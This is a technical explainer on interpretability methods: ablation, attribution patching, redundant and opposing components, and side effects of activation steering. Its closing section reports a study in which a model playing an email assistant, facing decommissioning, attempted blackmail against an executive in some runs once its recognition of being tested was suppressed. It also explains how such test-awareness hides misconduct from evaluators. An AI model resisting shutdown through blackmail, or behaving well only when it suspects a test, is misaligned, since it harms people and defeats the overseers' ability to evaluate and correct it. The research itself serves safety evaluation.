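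A component with a negative slope can still support the answer. For example, a head with own = 1 and γ = −0.3 contributes 0.7 in the intact model and 1.0 when the core is neutral. Such a head could fairly be called a "backup", except that it never switches off. In the clearest example from each of the four larger models, however, the component did oppose the answer. It lowered the right verdict's lead in the intact model, and lowered it by less when the core was neutral.

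The main limit is the narrow range of tasks. Apart from the ten heads in GPT-2 small, the evidence comes from one true/false question, read at a single token, and the researchers selected components whose output weights raise or lower words about truth. The law also holds only between doses of −1 and 1, beyond which the responses level off. Even within that range, a slightly curved line predicts responses at the extra doses better than a straight one. The measurements are averages over hundreds of statement pairs, so they could change smoothly even if a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results do not exclude components that are idle in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

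Even with these limits, the finding means that helping after an ablation is not enough to show that a component is a backup. The component may have been suppressing the answer before the ablation. The smooth response is also evidence against winner-take-all competition between the core and its counterweights, because that competition would have produced a jump.

### When the gradient vanishes

Ablating every component separately takes at least one run of the model for each. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing an activation from its gradient:

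estimated effect = (new activation − original activation) × gradient

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute the gradients give an estimate for every component at once. The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate as at the starting point, an assumption that fails when softmax is saturated.

The saturated head from the earlier example gives three tokens scores of 15, 10 and 5, so the first token has an attention weight of 0.993. Lowering that token's score to 5 reduces its weight to 0.007, a fall of 0.99. But the softmax derivative at the original scores is only 0.0067, and multiplying it by the change of 10 gives an estimated fall of 0.07. The estimate makes the token with nearly all the attention appear about 15 times less important than it is.

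Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in Pythia 12B, particularly among queries and keys. Their improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights with the new query or key and uses gradients only for the steps after that. In the example, it would use the true change of 0.99. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

Integrated gradients, an older remedy, averages the gradient over several points on the straight line from the changed input to the original one. For the same head, with evenly spaced points that end at the original score, the estimates are:

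| Points | Estimated fall in weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

With one point, integrated gradients is just the ordinary gradient, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that it is equally vulnerable to saturation. With two, the estimate is too large because one of the points falls where the weight changes fastest. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) compared the methods on small recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time, and found that integrated gradients resisted saturation much better than a single gradient did.

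Analysts can also use gradients only to choose which components to patch first. Kramár and colleagues rank components by their estimated effect, then patch them in that order to measure the actual effect. To check for important components that the ranking missed, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and use the results to estimate how large any missed effect could be.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares attribution methods by the components they select. It keeps a method's top-ranked components, replaces the activity of the others with activity from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the right answer's normal lead remains. It repeats this for selections of different sizes and combines the results into one score. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports average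 scores of 0.27 for a random ranking, 0.93 for a single gradient and 1.56 for integrated gradients.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's current leader, which learns its ranking of components instead of calculating it from a formula. The method gives every component an adjustable score. Each training step draws a random number k, mostly keeps the k highest-scoring components, and mostly replaces the rest. It then adjusts the scores to better preserve the original answer. On the benchmark's secret test set, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95.

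A score above 1 means that a selection of components favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. Leaving out components that suppress the answer is an easy way to get such a score. If some components add 8 to the answer's lead and others subtract 4, the whole model has a lead of 4. A selection that keeps only the first group doubles that lead, so it scores well despite omitting the second. Arora and colleagues regard the score's lack of an upper limit as a flaw and add a second measure, based only on whether the right answer stays ahead.

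### When effects cancel

Opposition also causes errors when a component's own effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 5 to a logit directly but also causes a later layer to subtract 4.5, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the later layer's response by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value, and the component drops far down the ranking.

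Kramár and colleagues found neurons like this, including two whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. They correct for this by repeating the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the results. In the example, blocking the opposing layer gives an estimate of 5. In a 24-layer model, the average would be about 0.27, which is still too low but might be enough for the component to be tested with real patching.

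Averaging over prompts can hide an effect in the same way. A head that adds 2 to the right answer's lead on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero. Averaging could therefore hide the Pythia head that Campregher and colleagues found, which favours the false word for places and the true word for languages. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute value of the effect. But this discards the effect's direction, so an analyst needs both the signed and absolute averages.

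Cancellation can also make credit too large. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces credit for an answer backwards through the model, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each part contributed. If two parts contribute 10 and −9.9, they sum to 0.1, and one unit of credit would split into shares of 100 and −99. To prevent this, the paper sets a minimum size for the total it divides by.

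They also found that a component can make a large contribution without being important to the task. On the indirect-object task, components in GPT-2 small's first layer received high credit, but they received similar credit on matched prompts without the task, so they seem to act like a constant offset. Components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the main contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the matched prompts. Comparing the two sets of prompts therefore separated the components that the task depends on from those that contribute whether or not the task is present.

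### When either of two causes is enough

Ablating one component at a time also fails when either of two components would be enough to produce the output. Edin and colleagues give the example of an attention head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The head outputs 1. If an analyst removes either of the first two tokens from the competition, softmax moves its weight to the other and the output is still 1. Removing both changes the output to 0.

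The gradient also misses both tokens. Raising the first score moves weight from one token to another with the same value, so the gain and the loss cancel. Edin and colleagues looked for cases in which several tokens with noticeable weight had almost the same effect on the output. They found such cases in every input they tested, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset.

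Their remedy is to calculate the gradients with a flatter softmax, as if the scores were closer together. This brings other tokens into the comparison and better estimates what happens when an analyst lowers both scores at once. Adding this correction and two others to the single-gradient method raised its average benchmark score from 0.93 to 2.13, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients. The advantage over integrated gradients disappeared on a related score that ignores the sign of each component's effect, so some of it may come from more accurately distinguishing supporting components from opposing ones.

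Philosophers call this overdetermination. Edin and colleagues illustrate it with Judea Pearl's firing squad, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have killed him. If we test each soldier separately, neither caused the death, because the prisoner would have died even if that soldier had not fired. Testing them together correctly identifies the two shots as the cause, because the prisoner would have survived if neither soldier had fired.

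In preemption, one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. Suppose one soldier shoots a prisoner, and a second soldier would have done so if the first had not. The prisoner would have died even without the first soldier, but only the first soldier's shot caused the death. McGrath and colleagues describe a toy form of self-repair with this structure, in which a component supplies a signal u and a backup supplies u only if the signal is missing. They ask whether the responsible component is the one that acted or the circuit that would have replaced it, and suggest that the theory of actual causality, which tries to identify the causes of particular events, could help.

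The table compares these cases with ordinary addition and with the counterweight from the earlier example. A and B are two components, and each number is the drop in the answer's score.

| Case | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | B in the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 5 | Adds 2 |
| Overdetermination | 0 | 0 | 5 | Active, sufficient alone |
| Preemption | 0 | 0 | 5 | Silent |
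| Counterweight | 3.5 | −1 | 4 | Subtracts 1 |

Joint ablation reveals overdetermination and preemption but cannot distinguish them. To do that, the analyst has to check whether B was active before the ablation. A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects does not prove redundancy, because a counterweight can also produce one (4 compared with 2.5 in the counterweight row). The sign of B's own effect distinguishes the two cases, because removing a counterweight raises the score.

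In a winner-take-all circuit, the winning unit preempts its rivals. In the two-unit circuit at w = 2, inputs of 1.0 and 0.9 produce activities of 1.0 and 0, and ablating the first unit raises the second to 0.9. If both units support the same answer, the output hardly changes and the winner seems unimportant. If they support different answers, the output switches to the second unit's answer. In both cases, ablating the silent unit in the intact model has no effect, even though that unit determines what the model does once the winner is removed.

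An experimenter can start from the working model and damage one component, or start from a fully damaged model and repair one, and this choice affects which causes the experiment can find. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which two components can combine. An AND gate needs both, an OR gate needs either, and an ADDER sums them.

| Combination | Damage one component | Repair one component |
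|---|---|---|
| AND | Output fails, so both show up | Nothing happens, so neither shows up |
| OR | Nothing happens, so neither shows up | Output returns, so both show up |
| ADDER | Output falls, so both show up | Output rises, so both show up |

The study confirmed the pattern in a toy transformer with two heads. Methods that remove components one after another, or that learn which ones to keep, did somewhat better. They found one of the two components in an OR gate, because removing the first makes the second necessary. But a list with only one of them would mislead an engineer about the effect of disabling it. Running the experiment in both directions finds all the components in these simple cases.

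Larger groups are harder to test because, as Arora and colleagues point out, a full account of n interacting components requires an intervention on every possible subset, or 2^n runs. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would require about 2 × 10^43 runs. An approach that needs fewer runs is to ablate the components already known to matter, then look for others whose ablation has become more damaging. Ahmad and colleagues cite Gong and colleagues (2026), who recover backup components this way.

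### How consistent and specific circuits are

Researchers usually use attribution to find a circuit, a small part of the model responsible for a behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether such circuits recur across examples of a task and whether they are specific to that task. The study used six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

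For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 per cent of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these selections. The units were attention heads and whole MLP layers in one version, and individual MLP neurons in the other. The ranges below cover two attribution methods.

| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
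|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's selection that is in the task's circuit | 78–89% | 3.9–4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7–5.4 points | 26.8–29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and layers were therefore consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but inconsistent. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP layers and three heads, one of which was an attention sink. Ablating a whole MLP layer removes thousands of neurons at once, some of which support the answer while others oppose it, so damage to other tasks is unsurprising. In the one model tested, circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

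The indirect-object task was an exception. Ablating its neuron circuit did not change accuracy, possibly because attention heads perform most of the computation for this task, and that version of the analysis excluded them.

The choice of attribution method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. At the level of heads and layers, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23 per cent of their combined components, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. A circuit found with one method may therefore reflect the method as much as the task.

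Rushing and Nanda are more optimistic about self-repair. They argue that it is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so the important ones will often still rank highest even when ablation greatly underestimates their effects. This argument works for finding the main supporters of an answer, but it is weaker for redundant components, whose separate effects can be zero, and for counterweights, whose effects change sign if the analyst measures them only after an ablation.

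### A more careful analysis

An analyst can avoid many of these errors with reasonable effort by using gradients to narrow the search and then intervening on the remaining components. The analyst should report each one's direct and total effects, with their signs, measured in the intact model. A component with a direct effect of 5 and a total effect of 0.5 is very different from one whose only effect is a direct contribution of 0.5, although ablating either lowers the score by 0.5.

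The next step is to ablate the candidates in pairs. Twenty components form 190 pairs, few enough to test on a modest set of prompts. Where the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, the analyst can check whether the second component was supporting the answer, opposing it or inactive before the first was removed. Restoring components in a damaged model will reveal some of the redundant components that single ablations miss.

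The ablations also need controls. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which can considerably change the size of the residual stream, or holding the model's rescaling fixed during the experiment. Replacement values should come from matched prompts, so that the analyst knows whether an ablation weakens a signal, removes it or reverses it.

Finally, the analyst should vary the signal in small steps within its natural range and plot the response separately for each prompt. A steady change from the first step would suggest a counterweight or a backup that is always partly on. A component that stays inactive until the signal falls below some level, then activates abruptly, is more likely to be behind a gate.

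## Why steering one behaviour changes others

Steering has the same problem as ablation, because changing one signal affects the rest of the model. A vector meant to make a model invent fewer facts may also shift the political views it expresses. Such side effects have at least four causes. The vector can overlap with other directions, and normalisation can shrink everything else in the stream. The other two causes are forms of competition, in which attention moves to different tokens or the steered feature inhibits or releases a rival.

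### What happens to the added vector

Engineers usually build a steering vector from two sets of prompts, one that brings out the behaviour and one that doesn't. They subtract the average activation on the second set from the average on the first. While the model runs, they add the resulting vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream at a chosen layer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) separates this direct addition from the model's reaction to it:

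steered final stream = original final stream + αv + R(α)

The term R(α) covers everything that later heads and neurons do differently because of the vector.

Steering one behaviour can change another if the steering vector overlaps with a direction the other depends on, even if the two behaviours don't interact. If a later component reads the residual stream along a direction r, adding a steering vector v with strength α changes that reading by α(v · r). When v and r have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2, a strength of 10 changes the reading by 2. Some overlap is likely when v is the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts, because it includes everything that differs between them on average. For example, if the truthful prompts are also more polite, the vector contains some politeness.

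Normalisation affects every other signal at once, because models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 rescale the stream before each attention and MLP block, as *Angular Steering* (2025) points out. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, use γ, the cosine between the steered stream and the steering direction, to describe how much of the stream the vector takes up. Everything else then makes up a share √(1 − γ²) of the total length. For a vector at right angles to the original stream, this gives:

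| Length of the vector relative to the stream | γ | Everything else shrinks by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 55% |

Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, holding γ fixed and varying only the length of the steered stream. When steering was strong, making the stream slightly longer reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and barely changed the intended effect. At γ = 0.7, rotating the stream without lengthening it leaves the original content at 71 per cent of its size. Lengthening the stream by a fifth raises that to 86 per cent, which makes the original content larger relative to what later layers add. This may explain the lower perplexity, and it resembles the researchers' suggestion that a longer stream leaves more room for other information.

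Attention shifts when steering changes some tokens' scores more than others'. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied the simplest case, in which the engineer adds a vector r with strength λ to a head's query. The score of token j then changes by:

λ (r · k_j) / √d

Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. Suppose three tokens have scores of 3, 2 and 1, and steering adds 2 to the third. The first token's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.42, although its own score stays at 3.

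On reasoning and instruction-following tasks, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens normally received 80 per cent of a head's attention, and steering often moved attention away from them. Luo and colleagues then took the heads most prone to this loss and removed only the part of the steering vector that caused it. The damage to other abilities fell by a factor of five to seven, while steering kept over 95 per cent of its effect. This is good evidence that competition between tokens causes side effects, at least when engineers steer queries.

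Attention weights seem to matter less when the vector goes into the residual stream. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from refusing requests. They then blocked different parts of the effect:

| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Changes in attention weights | 8.8% |
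| Changes in the values that heads read | 64% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLP layers | 45% |

The way attention combines values helps explain why the first figure is small. Adding the same vector at every position changes every value by the same amount, u. The attention weights sum to 1, so the head's output also changes by u, whichever tokens it attends to. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) derives this result for a simplified model without normalisation. It also reports that a vector for improving reasoning worked equally well when added after the attention step.

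These results concern only the intended effect of steering. Attention shifts could contribute little to refusal and still damage other abilities. If so, freezing the attention weights would remove side effects while mostly preserving the intended effect.

Weakening a feature through steering can make a rival that it inhibits more active. In the two-unit circuit at w = 0.5, inputs of 1.0 and 0.9 produce activities of 0.73 and 0.53. Adding 0.5 to the first input lowers the second unit's activity to 0.20, and subtracting 0.5 raises it to 0.87. The "known" and "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved the same way.

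*DifFRACT* (2026) describes a possible case in an image generator. One feature responds to the word "dog" and has many negative connections to later features. The researchers suspect that it suppresses cat features when the prompt asks for a dog. They report that switching between the two animals requires changing the "dog" word feature as well as the features for the animal.

### Telling the causes apart

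An engineer who sees a side effect can check which change makes it disappear.

| Suspected cause | Change that should remove the side effect |
|---|---|
| Overlap | Remove the part of the vector that lies along the other behaviour's direction |
| Normalisation | Hold the rescaling factors at their unsteered values |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights at their unsteered values |
| Inhibition or release | Cut the connection from the steered feature to its rival |

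The first three changes are best made separately and then together. If the rival's activity still shifts with all three in place, later components must be computing something different, and cutting the suspected connection tests whether inhibition is responsible. Timing also helps distinguish overlap from inhibition, because overlap changes a reading at the layer where the vector is added, whereas inhibition needs at least one further step of processing.

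Comparing a steering vector only with random vectors of equal length is not enough to show that its effect is specific to its task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors that represent simple word tasks. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, and four others of equal length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector scored 0.54 and a random one 0.18, which alone would have made the right vector look task-specific. But three vectors built from meaningful comparisons scored 0.61 to 0.67.

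The researchers also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtracting it early eliminated the effect. The effect survived only when they subtracted it at depths where unrelated vectors also began to change the answer. If the vector had quickly tipped a winner-take-all competition, the new winner could have stayed ahead after the subtraction, so the experiment gives no evidence of such a switch.

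### How common side effects are

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used five steering methods to try to make Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias. They then scored the steered models in nine areas related to safety.

| What they scored | Change |
|---|---|
| Social behaviours, such as flattery and favouring certain brands | Up to 76% worse |
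| Commonsense morality, after suppressing refusal | Up to 26% worse |
| Political views, after reducing hallucination | From 25% to the right to 28% to the left |
| Reasoning | Under 2% on average |

The large figures come from the worst of many combinations of model, method and target. On average, social behaviours and moral or political judgements changed by about 5 per cent in two of the models and over 10 per cent in Llama. Those averages exclude vectors that changed ordinary responses too much. Without that filter, side effects often more than doubled.

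Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political leaning to the left and Llama's to the right, so the link between hallucination and political leaning is specific to each model. Siu and colleagues suggest that features overlap by sharing directions, but they did not test this hypothesis.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to steer 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They succeeded with about 50 in each model, and scored all 67 each time they steered one. On average, steering one behaviour significantly changed 33 to 50 per cent of the others, or about 22 to 33 behaviours. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and the strongest exceeded a full point. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

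Normalisation alone therefore explains little of this pattern, since a random vector shrinks everything else as much as a meaningful vector of the same length. But the measure could miss some shrinkage, because each effect is the slope of a straight line fitted across the tested steering strengths, and a loss that is equal at positive and negative strengths doesn't change the slope.

Many of these side effects reflect a single pattern, which runs from elaborate answers to terse ones and accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation. For example, a vector that makes a model take more initiative also tends to produce longer explanations and fewer concise answers. The shared pattern can explain this without competition between dozens of separate behaviours.

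The overlap between two steering vectors poorly predicts how steering one behaviour will affect the other. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in these effects. One reason is that overlap is symmetric, but the effects often aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs.

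Mutual inhibition can't explain those pairs either, because it would make both effects negative. A different kind of overlap could explain them if the direction that produces a behaviour differs from the direction that later components use to detect it. The direction that produces thoroughness could then overlap with the one used to detect uncertainty, even if the direction that produces uncertainty doesn't overlap with the one used to detect thoroughness.

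Ong and colleagues used this distinction to predict side effects before steering. They estimated from ordinary text how a vector changes as it passes through a few layers, then measured its overlap with a probe for each behaviour. For the side effects predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. A simple linear account therefore captures part of the pattern. Using the true change in activations instead of the estimate helped only a little, so most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. Better probes might reveal inhibition that these couldn't detect.

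Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. Stronger steering generally produced more of the intended concept and more side effects. Any method that changed activations and made the model express the concept more strongly than a good prompt did also caused more overall damage. Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Normalisation would shrink the other signals about equally whether or not the vector was reversed, so these gains must depend on the vector's direction.

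### Suppressing features singly and together

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied both steering strength and the number of features steered. They chose three features in Qwen3 1.7B that respond to philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. They subtracted the features' directions while the model answered three questions about its interests and three practical requests: a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of car engines, and instructions for changing a tyre.

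Subtracting any one direction at a strength of 500 left the practical answers intact, but subtracting all three together often broke them. Some recipes kept their headings but contained meaningless codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+", and the engine explanation repeated "high-pressure" over and over. The codes appeared in 4 of the 12 recipes, 2 of the 12 tyre answers and only 1 of the 36 answers about the model's interests.

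The researchers checked whether any equally large disturbance would have the same effect.

| What they steered | Strength | Responses filled with codes |
|---|---|---|
| The three features together | −500 | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone | −1,000 | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions | −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | −500 | 0 of 360 |

In the first three rows, the steered stream was about 1.5 times its original length and had a cosine of 0.64 with the original. Normalisation therefore shrank the original content by about 36 per cent in each case, so it can't explain why the codes were so much more common when the researchers steered all three features. The other sets of features damaged the text in a different way, causing repetition or other obvious breakdown in 8 to 54 per cent of responses.

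Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that each feature can substitute for the others, so the model fails only when it loses all three. That would resemble the redundant causes that single ablations miss. But subtracting three directions at strength 500 disturbs the residual stream almost twice as much as subtracting one. A fairer comparison is with subtracting the philosophy feature at 1,000, where the evidence for a difference is seven responses against one.

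The method also subtracts a fixed amount whether or not a feature is active. If a philosophy feature is inactive while the model writes a soup recipe, the subtraction adds a large opposite signal instead of removing anything the model was using. An experimenter could test whether the features compensate for one another by suppressing one within its natural range and measuring whether the other two become more active.

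In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) suppressed a prominent feature in a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The model then wrote longer answers with more phrases about checking its own work. Suppressing other features made those phrases less frequent. The first feature may have been restraining self-checking, or the model may have been reacting to text that the intervention had already damaged.

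### When a model returns to the question

A model can also recover from steering while the vector is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call this Endogenous Steering Resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations and steered every generated token towards an unrelated feature, at a strength chosen for each feature so that the first answer scored about 30 out of 100. A judge model scored the responses and counted a new attempt only where the text explicitly started again.

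In one trial, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while the steering vector pushed it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability. Its score rose from 0 on the first attempt to 75 on the second, although the second included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, a rule in optics.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of about 4,900 steered trials and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved theirs in under 1 per cent. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. The experiment can't show whether size, architecture or training explains the difference. It also doesn't count cases where a model drifts back to the topic without an explicit restart.

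The restart might mean that the model detects the steering vector inside its own activations. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues turned steering off and started Llama 3.3 70B's answers with the openings of off-topic answers it had given while steered.

| Condition | Responses that restart | Restarts that improve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steered, on the same prompts | 2–3% | About 50% |
| Unsteered, given the off-topic opening | 7–13.5% | About 95% |

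Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to prompt a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterwards. McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text in 447 cases, using a separate relevance score. Text with no helpful opening scored 8.7, text that followed an on-topic opening scored 30.4, and text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. An on-topic opening therefore accounts for roughly half of the gain. However, the comparison favours the corrected text because it includes only cases where the new attempt had improved.

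The researchers also looked for features that contribute to restarts. They compared correct pairs of questions and answers with shuffled ones and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting these to zero cut the share of responses with repeated attempts by a quarter, from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, and successful recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. First answers were about as good as before. Zeroing random features with similar activity didn't reduce recoveries. Zeroing the 26 features on new prompts reduced recoveries by 30 to 45 per cent.

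These features contribute to self-correction, but they don't all simply detect off-topic answers. About half were more active on answers that matched the question, and zeroing only those reduced recoveries about as much as zeroing only the other half. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that some of the features may inhibit or gate others, but they did not test this.

Most of the evidence points to ordinary self-correction, because the text the model has already written is enough to trigger the restart. The question and the corrected text then push the model towards the topic while the vector pushes it away, as in an output contest. Three quarters of the repeated attempts also still occur without the 26 features.

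Internal competition could still explain part of the recovery. Researchers could test this by running the steered model twice on the same corrected text, once intact and once with the 26 features removed, and measuring the later features that the vector normally activates. If those later features became more active when the 26 were removed, the 26 had been inhibiting them.

### Testing more than one strength

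Stronger steering doesn't always have a larger effect. Recoveries in Llama 3.3 70B were most common at intermediate strengths. Weaker steering left the answer on topic, and stronger steering reduced the text to repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a more surprising response in Qwen3 1.7B when they steered the feature for AI disclaimers and asked the model about itself.

| Strength | Responses with a disclaimer |
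|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3% |
| −500 | 73% |
| 0 | 88% |
| 500 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0% |

Strengthening the "disclaimer" feature removed the disclaimers. At a steering strength of 500, the model often wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. An engineer who tested only strengths of −1,000 and 0 would have expected strengthening it to add disclaimers.

Part of the change at 500 is damaged text. Only 12 of 96 responses at that strength were varied and free of repeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering, yet a standard check for loops and very short answers flagged none of them. Steering a feature in Gemma 2 2B at a strength of −200 damaged the text less, with nearly nine in ten responses free of repetition. Disclaimers fell from 97 to 61 per cent, and the share of responses written as "we" rose from 6 to 100 per cent. Weakening the disclaimer may have released another way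 of speaking, but this can't be distinguished from overlap using the text alone.

A steering test needs to cover several strengths in both directions and check at each one that the text is still coherent. It also needs to score each behaviour that matters separately, because success on the target behaviour is weak evidence about the others. For example, an engineer who uses steering to remove a model's awareness of being tested also needs to measure its honesty and its willingness to refuse harmful requests at the same strength.

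## Whether one behaviour can hide another

One behaviour or internal state masks another when it keeps the other from showing in the output, so that removing the first lets the second appear. When engineers remove a model's awareness of being tested, its behaviour sometimes gets worse, which suggests that the awareness was masking the worse behaviour.

### Three ways to hide a behaviour

Suppose a model would sometimes threaten a person who plans to shut it down, but never does so in safety tests because it recognises them as tests. If this is an output contest, the model computes both a threat and a refusal, and recognising the test adds enough support to the refusal for it to win. If it is gating, recognising the test switches off the threat before the model computes it, much as the "known" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku switch off its default apology. Alternatively, there may be no threat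 to suppress, because the model makes threats only when it believes the danger is real, and it does not believe this in a test it recognises.

| Mechanism | What a monitor would see during a test | What would reveal the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Output contest | Activity for both the refusal and the threat | Weakening the refusal or strengthening the threat |
| Gating | The refusal and the signal that inhibits the threat | Removing the inhibiting signal |
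| Unmet condition | Only the refusal | Meeting the condition |

An unmet condition is the hardest to find because it could be almost anything. If the behaviour appears whenever the model doesn't recognise a test, testers can reveal it by removing that recognition. If it depends on a secret phrase, they have to guess the phrase, and nothing inside the model is strictly masking the behaviour.

An output contest leaves the most evidence. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 questions with no generally accepted right answer, such as whether to choose improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then started its answer with the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" became prominent in the Jacobian lens, which shows the words that an activation tends to make the model say. The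 model still argued for the inserted option in 88 per cent of cases.

However, a visible trace of a response doesn't prove that something suppressed it. The letter-counting models also carried the correct count internally, but a weak signal explained their wrong answers at least as well as late suppression did.

### The blackmail experiment

In the most direct test of whether recognition hides misconduct, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant. While reading a company's emails, it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to decommission it that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, then "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" at the announcement. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, so the model had apparently noticed that the situation was artificial.

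Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues collected 28 lens words that indicated this recognition, including "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark". They removed the corresponding directions from the residual stream at every position, from just over a third of the way through the model until near the end. They then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal.

| Result | Intact model | Recognition removed |
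|---|---|---|
| Runs that state the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs that attempt blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In the large majority of the altered runs, the model still declined, reasoning that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation. Its good behaviour therefore doesn't depend only on recognising the test.

### What 180 clean runs can rule out

If a model attempts blackmail with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no attempts in 180 independent runs is:

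(1 − p)^180

If the true rate were about 1.7 per cent, the chance of seeing no attempts in 180 runs would be 5 per cent, so 0 of 180 rules out higher rates with 95 per cent confidence. The altered model made attempts in 13 of 180 runs, a rate of 7.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 12 per cent. If removing the directions had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the altered model's half of the runs would be about 1 in 10,000.

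The limit of 1.7 per cent applies only while the model recognises the test as often as it did here. If r is the share of runs in which it does so, the rate a tester measures is a mixture:

measured rate = r × (rate with recognition) + (1 − r) × (rate without recognition)

Suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of tests and never attempts blackmail in those, but attempts it 7.2 per cent of the time when it doesn't recognise the test. The measured rate would be 0.36 per cent, and a tester would see no attempts in 180 runs more than half the time. In real use, where the model had no reason to suspect a test, it would attempt blackmail in the same situation 20 times as often as in the tests. To rule out a rate above 1.7 per cent when the model doesn't suspect a test, the tester would need 180 runs in which it failed to recognise the test, or about 3,600 runs in total.

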